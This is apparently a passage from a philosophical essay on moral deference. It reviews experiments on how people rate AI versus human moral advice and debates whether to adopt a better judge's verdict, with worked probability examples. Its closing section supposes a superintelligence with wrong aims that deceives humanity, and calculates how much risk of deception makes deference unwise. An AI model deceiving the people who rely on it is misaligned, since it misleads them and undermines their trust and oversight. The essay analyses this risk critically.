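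People may also be rating the prose. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes their result to style. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites evidence from healthcare that people's willingness to follow an artificial adviser's ethical recommendations depends on how intelligent it seems, which its voice can affect. Terwiesch himself told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can convince people that its ethical advice is good.

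What people believe about an adviser also affects how they rate its advice. In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people into three groups and gave each person five of the dilemmas. One group saw no advice and said whether they would prefer to get it from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27.4 per cent of the dilemmas. A second group read both pieces of advice, with the sources labelled, and found the AI's more useful 46.8 per cent of the time. A third group read the same advice without labels and found the AI's more useful 53.7 per cent of the time.

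The large rise from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent is hard to interpret, because the first group said whose advice they would prefer and the second said which advice was more useful. The smaller difference between the second and third groups is better evidence, because they answered the same question about the same advice. The label alone seems to have lowered the AI's figure by about seven percentage points.

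Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found something similar, though their evidence is less direct. Their team, which included a Google DeepMind researcher, collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two older models from the GPT-3.5 family. Another 230 people then read answers, said whether they agreed with each one, and guessed whether a human or a machine had written it, earning a few pence for each correct guess. With the original answers, they guessed correctly 64 per cent of the time for one model and 71 per cent for the other.

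In the dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as the footbridge case, participants agreed more with the machines' answers than with the humans'. Yet they agreed less with answers they *believed* came from a machine, whoever had written them. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. But nobody told the participants who had written each answer, so disagreeing with an answer could have led them to think it came from a machine. For example, someone who dislikes a cold calculation of how many lives to save may conclude that a machine wrote it. Participants also used spelling to guess who had written an answer. When the researchers had a model rewrite some of the machine answers to be shorter and include typing errors, people found them harder to identify as machine-written.

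People might be more careful about advice when they are going to follow it than when they are only rating it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested what changes people's own moral judgments. In the first study, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half of the participants thought it came from Frederick Shields, described as having a PhD in philosophy. The advice favoured either the selfish or the unselfish option, and which one it favoured shifted people's answers by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Participants rated Shields as more reliable than the AI but did not follow his advice significantly more.

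The second study, with 490 people, tested whether an adviser's record makes a difference. Participants first put their own questions to a chatbot called AdviceAI. It gave half of them sensible answers and the other half useless ones, such as telling someone whose teammates were not doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the sensible version at 38 and the useless one at −33. Both versions then gave the same advice about the laptop or a similar dilemma. The advice changed people's answers, and the researchers found no sign that it changed them less when it came from the useless version.

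That could be reasonable, because a good argument is good whoever makes it. So in the third study Landes and colleagues varied the reasons. All 663 participants dealt with the sensible chatbot, which then recommended the selfish option. It gave some of them plausible reasons, such as that the extra $100 would be useful. It gave others no reasons and just described the situation again. A third group got absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and might feel unappreciated at $200. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points towards keeping the promise. But the recommendation with no reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and plausible reasons did not move them significantly further.

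Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice if it seems good enough and contains nothing obviously wrong. The plausible reasons may have been too obvious to add much, since anyone can see the use of $100. The participants also had nothing at stake, and a person whose father is dying would presumably take more care. But people who had rated an adviser as nearly worthless still changed their minds when it gave them a sensible-sounding answer. If the daughter is at all like them, her friend's good record may influence her inclination to keep quiet less than she thinks.

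## What may be wrong with taking a moral view on trust

Suppose the daughter could be sure that her friend is a better judge than she is. According to premise (3), she should then adopt the friend's verdict in place of her own. Many people would still think less of her for doing so, and philosophers disagree about whether that reaction would be right.

Howell finds his way around New York with Google Maps and sees nothing wrong with that. He then imagines an app called Google Morals, which always answers moral questions correctly. He could ask it whether he may eat a steak, and the daughter could ask it whether to tell her father that his son is not coming. Howell thinks something would still be wrong with relying on this app, even if moral truths are objective.

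The difficulty of telling who is reliable and the risk of being lied to do not explain why it seems odd to take a moral view on trust, since neither applies to Google Morals. Howell also imagines a brain scanner that could show what someone really believes about a moral question. No one could deceive the person reading the scan, but it would still seem odd for that person to adopt a moral belief because the scan showed that someone else held it.

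But people may find it hard to set these worries aside. *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* (Brick 2024) describes an experiment by James Andow, who found that people are less likely to count a moral belief as knowledge if it rests on testimony rather than first-hand experience. He did not find this for descriptive beliefs. His results suggested that people trust moral testimony less because they expect more disagreement and deception about morality. So some of the unease about Google Morals may carry over from doubts about real advisers.

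Howell separates the act of deferring from the person who defers. It may be right to use a flat-head screwdriver when there is no Phillips to hand, though a Phillips would have been better. Similarly, the daughter may be right to defer, though it would have been better if she had not needed to. Philosophers who think moral deference is generally bad in some way are called pessimists, and those who disagree are called optimists. A pessimist who criticises only the person can accept premise (3).

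### Missing the reasons

Hills is the best-known pessimist. Brick quotes her example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral issues. Without thinking any further about them, Eleanor asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why. Someone with moral understanding in Hills's sense can explain a verdict, follow other people's explanations, work out a verdict from the reasons for it, and judge new cases. If the daughter learns from Google Morals only that she should keep quiet, she gains none of these abilities. She would have to consult it again if her father turned out to have six months to live, or if he asked her directly.

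Hills also thinks understanding affects how much credit people deserve. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give their customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and held that only the first one's action has moral worth. Hills considers a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. He means well, but he is not responding to what makes it right, such as the fact that the money belongs to the customer. In her view, he does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth.

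Howell replies with an example of two people whose priest has told them that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, while Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong, which she happens to have learned from the priest. Howell thinks that Sally acts for the right reason. Hills could answer that Sally still does not know why lying is wrong. But it seems harsh to give her no credit, since she cares about doing right and has taken sensible steps to find out what is right.

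The philosopher Julia Markovits also denies that deference rules out moral worth. As Hills recounts her argument, a patient who takes a medicine because his doctor recommended it has a good reason to take it, even though only the doctor knows how it works. If his motive is also of the right sort, he seems to have done the right thing for the right reason. Hills asks how Markovits would then distinguish the patient from the doctor, who has expertise he lacks. They do differ, but that does not show that the patient should not have taken the medicine.

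Two more of Howell's characters suggest that lack of understanding is not the whole problem with moral deference. Sam has written one excellent dissertation defending utilitarianism and another opposing it. He can explain and defend the answer that each theory gives to almost any moral question. He asks Google Morals which theory is true, gets the answer that it is utilitarianism, and concludes that he should cut up a healthy man called Harold and use his organs to save five people. If the app is right, Sam understands why he should do this at least as well as anyone, yet he has deferred on the crucial question of which theory is true. Ursula reliably does the right thing and feels as she should, but she is bad at explaining herself and cannot follow complicated explanations. She lacks understanding in Hills's sense, but there is a lot to admire about her.

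The usual explanation of what is wrong with moral deference is that it fails to give us what we need for virtue or moral worth. Max Lewis objects in *The New Puzzle of Moral Deference* (2020) that this explanation would also count against methods that hardly anyone minds. One is *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a claim by showing that it leads to something absurd. Suppose a student believes that we should always save the greater number. He notices that this would require killing one person to save several, finds that absurd, and gives up the principle. He now has good reason to think the principle is false, but he may not know what is wrong with it. Intuition has the same limitation. *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (Fileva 2022) points out that few philosophers object to relying on intuitions about runaway trolleys, even though philosophers have struggled to say what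 distinguishes one trolley case from another.

Lewis adds that people who defer are sometimes better placed to gain what they were missing than people who use these methods. For instance, the daughter could ask her friend to explain the verdict, which she could not do if she had relied on an intuition.

In *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Davia and Palmira describe cases in which deferring makes no difference to how much moral understanding you end up with. In one, you know that a neurosurgeon will erase your memory of how you made a moral decision, so you will end up with no understanding whether or not you defer. In another, you know that a panel of excellent moral philosophers will discuss the question with you thoroughly after you decide, so you will end up with plenty either way. Davia and Palmira find deference suspicious in both cases. The second case is less persuasive,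 because someone who trusts a friend tonight and will hear all the arguments tomorrow does not seem to have done anything very bad.

Even Hills does not think that everyone should avoid deferring. A temperate person can drink one glass of wine and stop, but someone who cannot stop after one should not try to copy her. Similarly, Hills says, some people should exercise what moral understanding they have, and others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. So her account describes a morally ideal person and leaves open what the daughter should do if she is not one.

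### Character and feeling

Howell's own explanation is that deference does not give people virtues. A generous person gives reliably, is glad to do it, and believes that she should, and each of these supports the others. Google Morals can supply only the belief. Someone could learn from it that she should give much of her money away and still not want to, or give it away and resent doing so. Howell compares her to someone who accepts on an expert's word that *Aida* is a great opera but gets nothing out of listening to it.

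The need to defer may also reveal that something was already missing in a person. We would not think badly of a man who had to look up the way from New York to Boston, but if he had to look up whether suffering is bad, we would suspect that other people's suffering did not bother him much. Howell's character Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he has to ask Google whether it is bad to cause pain unnecessarily. Gary has intuitions but does not trust them, and he checks every moral question with the app. Howell grants that Gary has one real virtue, because he wants to get moral questions right and is good at it. But if Gary visits a sick neighbour on the app's advice, the visit shows only this virtue, not whether he is kind.

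This explanation works best for Urkel. It works less well for the daughter, because her uncertainty is not a sign of bad character. She has to ask for help because she cares about both her father's peace of mind and his right to the truth, and someone who cared about only one of them would have found the question easy.

Hills objects that a belief taken on trust need not remain isolated. It may fit easily with the rest of what someone thinks, and it may move her to act. Someone who "just sees" that an act is right can also fail to care about it. And trusting a reliable person may be a first step towards a better character. Howell accepts that children have to defer if they are to become moral agents at all. And since nobody is still deferring once a belief rests on her own reasons, what he objects to is staying dependent on someone, which a person who defers today may not do. (According to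 *Moral deference and morally worthy attitudes*, moral deference makes people strongly disposed not to try to acquire the sensitivity they lack.)

Guy Fletcher and David Enoch put more weight on emotion. In Fletcher's example, which Brick quotes, someone gives you tickets to a boxing match while you are on holiday. A friend tells you the stadium is on 21st Street, and you set off. She then tells you that watching boxing is wrong, and you go back to your hotel. It seems sensible to take her word about the street but odd to take it about the boxing.

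Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, is an optimist, but he agrees that moral deference seems fishy. His explanation, as Fileva describes it, is that we expect people to respond emotionally to the particular features that make an act right or wrong. Watching boxing, for example, might be wrong because two men are damaging each other's brains to entertain you. If you know only that it is wrong, you can regret that it is wrong, but you can't be horrified by what makes it wrong, because you don't know what that is. Philosophers would call your regret *de dicto*, because it is about wrongness as such, and horror at the brain damage *de re*, because it is about what makes the act wrong.

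Enoch notes in *Moral Deference* that we feel the same unease about opaque evidence in general. If a coin always landed heads when an act was wrong, forming moral beliefs by tossing it would be just as strange, even though nobody would be deferring to anyone.

Fileva replies that we often accept moral judgments made without emotion. A woman who reads about a calamity in a distant country may judge that it is terrible without being distressed, and nobody thinks she has formed her belief improperly. This is a good objection to the claim that deference is wrong because it lacks feeling. It is weaker if the claim is only that people who respond with feeling are better in that respect, since the woman might be a better person if the news upset her.

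### Being true to oneself

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggests that moral deference bothers us because we think people should be true to themselves. Brick tested this on 451 people living in the United States. Half read about a woman named Eleanor who takes her friend's word that eating meat is wrong. The other half read a version in which Eleanor hears the same claim but thinks it through herself. In both versions, she concludes that eating meat is wrong and becomes a vegetarian. On a five-point scale, participants rated Eleanor 2.50 for being true to herself when she deferred and 3.82 when she thought it through. They also felt less positive about her when she deferred (2.86 versus 3.60), and the ratings for being true to herself statistically accounted for most of this second difference.

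A second study, with 901 people and seven-point scales, added a case in which Eleanor wants to know how to cook meat. Participants felt equally positive about her whether she took her friend's word that a searing pan is best or looked into it herself. They rated her as somewhat less true to herself if she took her friend's word (4.85 against 5.60), but the difference was twice as large when the question was whether to eat meat at all (3.59 against 5.09).

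The comparison is not quite fair. In the story about the ethics of meat, Eleanor asks her friend "rather than thinking further", but the story about cooking doesn't mention that she stopped thinking. Participants may have disliked her laziness more than her trust. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who disapproved of Eleanor for some other reason might have been less willing to call her true to herself.

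Even if Mogensen is right about the source of our unease, the unease may not be justified. Brick thinks whether it is justified depends on what people mean by being true to oneself. If they mean having different opinions from everyone else, it is hard to see why that would be good. If they suspect Eleanor of being a poser who passes off borrowed opinions as her own to impress people, she could avoid the charge by saying where she got them. Mogensen himself doubts that the ideal of authenticity survives scrutiny. The daughter should presumably care more about whether she wrongs her father than whether her decision expresses who she is.

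Some philosophers appeal to autonomy instead. But Howell points out that a person can freely choose to defer and then freely choose whether to act on what she has learned. Fileva finds a more troubling case in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. The butler Stevens has spent his life trusting Lord Darlington, who turns out to have been badly misguided. "I can't even say I made my own mistakes," Stevens says, and he asks what dignity there is in that. His regret is easy to share, but much of it depends on Darlington having been wrong. If Darlington had been as wise as Stevens believed, Stevens would have spent his life on something worthwhile, and we might wish only that he had known why it was worthwhile.

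### Equals, experts and moral facts

Sarah McGrath thinks that our unease about moral deference is a problem for moral realism. Davia and Palmira illustrate her challenge with two conversations. Luc asks a geography expert where Tartu is and believes her when she says Estonia. John asks Stephanie, whom he takes to be a moral expert, whether eating meat is permissible, and believes her when she says yes. Only John's belief seems suspicious. They set out the argument as follows:

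- If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
- If there are moral experts, it should not seem suspicious to defer to them.
- It does seem suspicious.
- So moral realism is false.

Relativists and emotivists can explain the difference easily, because they do not believe in deep, unobvious moral facts for an expert to discover. Davia and Palmira point out that the argument is a problem not only for realists. Korsgaard is a constructivist, but on her view some acts are wrong from anyone's point of view, so she too must explain why we should not ask an expert which acts these are.

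Their own answer is that John and Stephanie are equals. McGrath had to exclude cases in which Stephanie knows more non-moral facts, or in which John is biased, tired or drunk, because deference seems reasonable then. In one remaining case, John slaps Alonzo for interpreting his question uncharitably, and defends himself by saying that Stephanie told him it was permissible. But if John knows as much as Stephanie and reasons as well, they are epistemic peers, and no one should defer completely to a peer, in morality or anything else. Even philosophers who think that peers should revise their views when they disagree recommend only meeting halfway or suspending judgment.

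This explains why it would be odd for John to take Stephanie's word, but it cannot explain what is wrong with Google Morals, since nobody is its peer. Davia and Palmira allow that there may be moral experts we could defer to without suspicion. If most of us are usually equally good judges of morality, we may have learned in ordinary conversations to distrust moral deference, then carried the habit over to cases where one person is the better judge. That habit would give the daughter no reason to reject a verdict from someone she knew to be a better judge.

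Suppose instead that McGrath's argument succeeds and there are no moral facts of the kind realists believe in. That would cast doubt on whether anyone is a better judge, at least in the realist's sense, but it would not show that we should refuse to defer to better judges. So it would be an objection to premise (2), not to premise (3).

Fileva rejects McGrath's explanation because she thinks we do believe in moral truth and expect everyone to help find it. We leave physics to physicists because the rest of us would only get in the way. But she argues that a community is more likely to find moral truth if it consults everyone's arguments and intuitions, since no single person can take in every perspective. We therefore discourage people from saying "I believe the war is just because Beth told me that it is", so that they stay in the habit of thinking. Fileva accepts that some religious and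 traditional societies encourage deference instead.

Fileva's argument is mainly about habits shared by a whole community. As she acknowledges, any one person may still have the best chance of being right by deferring. The argument also weakens as the judge becomes more reliable. A community with Google Morals, for example, would have much less need to pool its guesses.

### The risk of doing wrong

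The explanations so far mostly concern what deferring shows about the people who defer, or does to them. Enoch's main argument for deference concerns the people they might wrong. In *Moral Deference*, he holds that, other things being equal, everyone has a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong. If someone is more likely to be right than you are, this duty will sometimes require you to defer to them, and doing so may be admirable.

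Suppose that the friend is right about nine in ten questions like the daughter's, and the daughter about seven in ten. In a hundred such cases, she would do wrong in about thirty if she followed her own judgment and in about ten if she always followed the friend's. We would think very badly of a surgeon who lost thirty patients in a hundred, knew that a colleague would have lost only ten, and went on operating because he valued exercising his own skill.

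These figures give the number of mistakes but not their seriousness. If the daughter's thirty mistakes were lapses of tact and the friend's ten were cruelties, the daughter would do better to follow her own judgment. So she should presumably minimise the seriousness of the wrongs she risks as well as their number.

The argument most directly supports active deference, since the daughter's keeping quiet would reduce the risk just as much whether or not she believed she should. But the friend's record should also make her less sure that her father ought to know.

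Enoch gives an example from his own life, which Knutzen (2021) retells in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*. When fighting breaks out, Enoch, who is Israeli, gets swept up in the national mood and regrets it weeks later. From the beginning, his colleague Alon tends to hold the view Enoch reaches only after calming down. So when a new conflict starts, Enoch thinks he should adopt Alon's opinion, especially if he has to vote. His evidence about Alon is much like the daughter's evidence about her friend.

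Hills quotes a similar case from the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter sincerely opposes sexism but is not good at recognising it unless it is blatant. Some women tell him that certain men are sexist, and he cannot see why they think so. Jones says he should have been willing to take their word for it. If he waited until he could see the reasons himself, he would be relying on the ability he lacks.

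Sreenivasan defends deference without conceding that there is anything fishy about it, and calls his defence "a plea without excuses". He returns to the man who asked Gina whether generosity required him to pay for his cousin's hotel. Suppose the man cannot understand why it does not. He can trust Gina, guess or do nothing, and none of these will give him understanding. The value of understanding is therefore no reason for him not to trust her. If he falls short of an ideal moral agent, he already did so before he asked her.

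Now suppose the man could and should have worked out the answer himself. If he trusts Gina, he is at fault for not working it out. But he would be equally at fault if he guessed, so Sreenivasan concludes that the objection is not specific to deference.

The first half of this argument seems right, and it shows why a shortcoming in a person need not be a fault in what she does. The second half is less convincing. People who could solve a moral problem usually give up because someone they trust has offered them an answer, not in order to guess. So even if deference is not itself the fault, it may often lead them into it.

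Paulina Sliwa, another optimist, argues that the standard examples mislead us. If someone has to ask whether it is wrong to kill innocent people, we are alarmed that he did not know, but he is right to ask. Fileva explains that Sliwa and the philosophers Daniel Groll and Jason Decker do not think this alarm is peculiar to morality, since we would also worry about an adult who believed that two and two make four only because someone had told him.

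Sliwa also criticises the distinction pessimists draw between deferring and taking ordinary moral advice. Hardly anyone objects to asking a friend whether an email was unkind, or whether it would be unfair to miss a colleague's leaving party. The friend may give reasons, but people often also trust her judgement of how much those reasons matter. If that is acceptable, at least some deference is too.

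Fileva replies that people can let a friend calculate the tip even if they could easily do it themselves, but they should not hand over a moral question just for convenience. This seems to be a real difference. Lewis (2020) argues more generally that explanations like Sliwa's, even taken together, do not cover every troubling case of moral deference.

### Deferring now and thinking later

Knutzen defends a moderate pessimism. He thinks there is a standing presumption against moral deference, but that other reasons can outweigh it, sometimes decisively. He is most concerned with how long people go on deferring. Suppose you tell him where arctic foxes live in Kamchatka, and that it would be wrong to hunt them to extinction. Twenty years later, no one will mind if he can still cite only you for the first claim, but he will have let himself down if he can still cite only you for the second, because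 by then he should have thought about it.

Knutzen rejects the idea that understanding is what gives us reason not to defer. If it were, people who were less likely to succeed in thinking for themselves would have less reason to try, so those with less education or intelligence should defer more. He wants an explanation that applies more equally. He may not be able to avoid this result altogether, since it is hard to see why someone who would almost certainly fail to make sense of a question should have as much reason to try as anyone else.

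Knutzen's own explanation appeals to several values. One is being able to justify ourselves to other people. If Tammy is a vegetarian only because Sam told her to be, she can look for arguments when someone challenges her, but they will not be her reasons for being a vegetarian. Another is correcting moral mistakes, which spread more easily when people copy one another. Thinking for ourselves also makes us better at reasoning about new cases. And because morality demands a lot of us, we should be able to understand the reasons for its demands. He imagines a society that ostracises anyone who fails to hop on one foot at the bus stop. Its members could learn and follow the rule perfectly without having any idea why they should.

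If the judge is known to be reliable, the worry about spreading mistakes largely disappears. But even if Sam were never wrong, Tammy's difficulty would remain, and it would still be valuable to see the point of what morality demands. These considerations are grounds for looking for the reasons eventually, but not for ignoring a better verdict in the meantime.

How much risk people may take to think for themselves depends on what is at stake. On the earlier figures, the daughter's chance of doing wrong is three in ten if she follows her own judgment and one in ten if she follows her friend's. So the value of deciding for herself would have to exceed a fifth of the badness of wronging her father. If the question were only whether to correct his story about a fishing trip, that fifth would be small, and she could reasonably decide for herself. Knutzen complains that Enoch finds nothing significant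 to weigh against the risk of doing wrong, and that even the smallest extra risk would therefore oblige people to defer.

Knutzen compares moral agents to parents. Someone else might raise your children better than you would, but you are not obliged to hand them over. The comparison supports him up to a point, because we do not expect people to live as safely as possible. But parents have a special claim to raise their own children, and it is less clear that the daughter has a similar claim to practise her moral judgment on a dying man. Knutzen himself thinks people clearly should defer when they have to act, the stakes are substantial, and they reasonably believe someone else is better placed to judge.

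The daughter's situation comes close to this, though she may still have a few days to think before she has to act. If she has not settled the question by then, she can follow her friend's advice and go on thinking. Her brother may one day ask why she let their father die believing he was on his way home. She could say that a wise friend had advised it, and he might not blame her for listening. But he would probably want to know why it was right, and she would need an answer of her own.

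## How much weight a better judge's verdict should carry

The daughter could follow her friend's advice and still wonder how confident to be in it. Under premise (3), she should replace her own verdict with her friend's, giving her own no weight. She might instead give both some weight, but her friend's more.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends the stricter rule for beliefs in general, including moral ones. As Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, puts it, an authority's believing something is a reason to believe it that replaces one's other reasons and "is not simply added to them". This is pre-emption, which she adapts from Raz's account of authority over action. The friend is an authority for the daughter if the daughter conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the friend believes than by working it out herself. (Zagzebski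 does not extend this to moral understanding, which she thinks nobody can get from testimony.)

On the total-evidence view, which Jennifer Lackey and others defend, the friend's verdict may be very strong evidence, but the daughter should weigh it with everything else she knows.

### A worked example

Suppose, as before, that the friend is right about nine in ten questions like this one and the daughter about seven in ten. Suppose also that "yes" is the right answer as often as "no", and that their errors are independent, so the friend is no more likely to be wrong when the daughter is. Out of a hundred questions, we should expect these results:

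| | Friend right | Friend wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter right | 63 | 7 |
| Daughter wrong | 27 | 3 |

The friend says silence is right, and the daughter says it is not. If silence is right, the chance that they answer this way is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. If it is not, the chance is 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.07. The probability that silence is right is therefore 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), about 0.79. If both had said it was right, the probability would have been 0.63/(0.63 + 0.03), about 0.95.

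If the daughter pre-empts, she will be 90 per cent confident in both cases. If she weighs the evidence, her confidence will vary, but she will still side with the friend whenever they disagree, because the friend is then 79 per cent likely to be right. Either way she will be right 90 times in a hundred. If she sided with herself in ten of the 34 disagreements, chosen at random, she could expect to be right only about 84 times. Philosophers call this the track-record argument, and it is the main argument for pre-emption.

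The argument shows which answer to prefer, but the daughter also needs to know how confident to be. Suppose she thinks that wrongly keeping the news from her father would be five times as bad as wrongly telling him. She should keep quiet only if the chance that silence is right is more than five in six, or about 0.83. She should keep quiet at 0.9 but tell him at 0.79. So the two rules can lead to opposite actions even when the same answer is more likely under both.

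Arnon Keren accepts pre-emption but objects to the track-record argument because people can also suspend judgment. If the daughter suspended judgment whenever she and the friend disagreed, she would avoid some false beliefs. Zagzebski replies that the friend can suspend judgment too, and that the daughter will do best to suspend when the friend does. On these figures, the reply works for most people. When they disagree, the friend is right 27 times for every 7 times she is wrong, so the daughter should suspend judgment only if she minds being wrong nearly four times as much as she values being right.

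The daughter's 70 per cent is also an average. Suppose she is right 95 per cent of the time on twenty of the hundred questions, and the friend is right 90 per cent of the time both on those and on the rest. If she trusted herself on those twenty and the friend on the other eighty, she would be right 91 times. But she has to know which twenty they are. If she picked the twenty she felt surest about, and was right about only 75 per cent of them, her total would fall to 87.

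### What the judge has already considered

The figure of 0.79 depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the friend has already taken account of everything behind the daughter's view, so that her disagreement is no sign that the friend has missed something. The friend's chance of being right is then 0.9 whether or not the daughter agrees, and the two would disagree about 25 questions in a hundred instead of 34. Pre-emption and the total-evidence view both give the correct answer here, because the daughter's opinion adds nothing to the friend's.

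In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited version of pre-emption. They argue that when a layperson learns what an authority believes, she usually also gets reason to think that the belief reflects a better evaluation of her own evidence than she could manage. In their view, she should therefore stop relying on that evidence directly.

An authority may lack some of the evidence that the person deferring to her has. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who planned a long flight as a trainee pilot. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called the plan nonsense and told him to fly lower and take a different route. The instructor gave no reason and set off in his own plane, and Bocheński followed. Jäger suspects that Bocheński had good reasons for his plan and that the instructor had not considered them.

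Even so, following the instructor's verdict was probably sensible, since a trainee can't easily tell how much his own reasons matter on a route he has never flown. It would have been better to give the instructor those reasons and ask again, as the daughter can do with the friend. If the friend doesn't know that the father never forgave his family for hiding his mother's illness, the daughter should tell the friend before deciding how far this weakens the friend's verdict.

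Pre-emption seems oddest when the two already agree. Jäger used this case against Zagzebski in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). If the daughter has a good reason for silence and learns that her friend also favours silence, pre-emption requires her to stop basing her belief on her own reason. Defenders of pre-emption answer that she would otherwise count the same reason twice, since the friend has probably relied on it too. Jäger replies that she has also learned that the friend thinks it a good reason, which is separate evidence. That seems right, but it doesn't show that her confidence should rise above 0.9. Her confidence should rise only if her reason, or her judgment of it, adds something to the friend's verdict.

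### Outrageous verdicts

Suppose a doctor who has always given good advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. Everyone in this debate thinks the patient is entitled to stop trusting her. Lackey worries that pre-emption leaves him no grounds to object, because he has set aside his own reasons for thinking that 4,000 pills would kill him.

A defender of pre-emption can answer that those reasons still bear on whether the doctor is an authority on this question. If the friend told the daughter to poison her father to spare him the news, the daughter should be much surer that this is wrong than that the friend is a good judge. But a defender who gives this answer concedes a lot to the total-evidence view, since the daughter then uses her own moral convictions to help decide whether to defer at all.

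*Preemptive Authority* points out that outrageousness alone is not enough reason to reject a verdict, because some outrageous verdicts are true. The reformer who condemned slavery must have sounded outrageous to most of her neighbours. Jäger lists several other grounds for rejection that Grundmann suggests: other authorities may disagree, the reasoning may contain a logical mistake, or the verdict may imply something that another field has shown to be false.

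These checks may all fail in a bad enough community. Lackey imagines people raised by terrorists or white supremacists. Their upbringing will shape which authorities they choose, and they will sincerely judge those authorities reliable. Jäger answers that the leaders they choose are not authorities, because an authority must really know better, though he admits that people will still choose the wrong ones. Weighing all their evidence would help these people only if some of it were good, and their upbringing may have left them with very little good evidence.

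Some critics doubt that someone else's verdict can pre-empt a person's own reasons for belief. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, argues that pre-emption makes sense for actions, because someone can have a reason not to act on a reason. For example, a judge may tell jurors to disregard a confession, and a juror can then vote without relying on it. But the instruction bears only on whether to believe the defendant is guilty because of the confession, not on whether the defendant is guilty, so the juror may be unable to stop finding the confession convincing. The daughter may likewise find it easier to keep quiet on her friend's word than to stop her own reasons from affecting what she believes.

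The total-evidence view is also hard to apply in practice, because the daughter would have to know how reliable she and the friend are and how far their errors overlap. People who overrate themselves will misjudge these things in their own favour, and might make fewer mistakes by simply believing the better judge. Zagzebski also objects that trust in some authorities is not a matter of percentages, since nobody says they are 70 per cent sure of one religion and 68 per cent sure of another. This describes loyalty well, but people who are loyal to a judge still have to ask how often the judge is right.

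### Doubt about the judge's aims

So far the friend has always said what she thinks. Zagzebski distinguishes an authority's belief from an authority's testimony, and the daughter hears only the testimony. However good the friend's beliefs are, they won't help the daughter if the friend keeps them to herself.

Suppose there is a chance *q* that the friend's verdict is no better than a coin toss, perhaps because she is tired of the subject and says whatever will end the conversation. If the daughter relied on the friend alone, she would be right with probability 0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q*, or 0.9 − 0.4*q*. This is better than her own 0.7 as long as *q* is below 0.5. So the daughter can have considerable doubts about whether her friend is trying and still do better to follow the friend's verdict than her own.

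A much smaller doubt is enough to make relying on the friend a mistake if the friend might be trying to mislead the daughter. Suppose the friend stands to inherit from the father, and fears that he will change his will if he hears about his son. If she wants to mislead the daughter, she will give the answer she believes is false, which will be wrong 90 per cent of the time. If the chance that she wants to do this is *q*, the daughter would be right with probability 0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q*, or 0.9 − 0.8*q*, by relying on her. This exceeds 0.7 only if *q* is below 0.25.

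A deceiver who does not know the right answer may give it by accident. If the friend were right only 60 per cent of the time, her attempts to mislead would fail four times in ten, but if she were never mistaken, they would always succeed. Greater insight therefore makes a badly motivated judge more dangerous, and it does little to make up for doubt about her motives. If the accuracy of the friend's private judgements rose from 90 per cent to 100, the highest chance of deception the daughter could accept would rise only from 25 per cent to 30.

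These calculations assume that a deceiver always lies, but a clever one would not. She might give honest, excellent advice about weddings and family disputes for twenty years and lie only about the will. Her record would be evidence of her insight, but almost no evidence of what she would do when she had something to gain.

The daughter's own opinion gives her some protection. Suppose she starts with a 25 per cent suspicion of deception. A deceiver would disagree with her 66 per cent of the time and an honest friend 34 per cent of the time, so a disagreement should raise her suspicion to about 39 per cent. If she had pre-empted, she would have lost this evidence. Hexsel's partial defence of pre-emption, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, still allows people to disagree with authorities in a limited range of cases. Doubts about an authority's aims seem a natural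 case to include.

Jäger's definition requires an authority to be "able, and prepared" to help the other person reach the truth. A deceiver would therefore not count as an authority, and a rule of deferring to authorities would not apply to her. But the daughter would then have to settle her doubts about the friend's aims before she could know whether to use the rule.

### Deferring to a machine

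The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, on the grounds that its beliefs are more likely to be true than human beliefs. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* cites his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for this principle.

Bostrom's principle of deferring to a superintelligence is hard to fault as a claim about what to believe once we know its beliefs, provided that it also judges the question at hand better than we do. It might know far more physics than we do without being any better at seeing what is good. But people would learn its beliefs only from what it told them or did, and it could mislead them if it had the wrong aims. Bostrom was well aware of this problem, since much of his book is about the danger that a superintelligence would have the wrong aims, but his short statement of the principle does not mention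 it.

Suppose the superintelligence is never mistaken but might be a deceiver that always gives the wrong answer. People would then do better to rely on it only if the chance of deception were smaller than their own chance of error. They could accept up to a 30 per cent chance of deception on a question they get wrong 30 per cent of the time, but only up to 5 per cent on one they get wrong 5 per cent of the time, such as whether some obviously cruel policy is wrong. The principle is therefore most useful where human judgment is poor, which is also where people would find it hardest to notice a lie.

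Humanity also has more than one judge to consult. If eleven people were each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right about 92 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the friend. If all eleven deferred to her, their vote would be no more reliable than her opinion. People share many of their moral errors, so a real majority would do worse. Still, a superintelligence has to be a better judge than people are collectively, not just better than each person.

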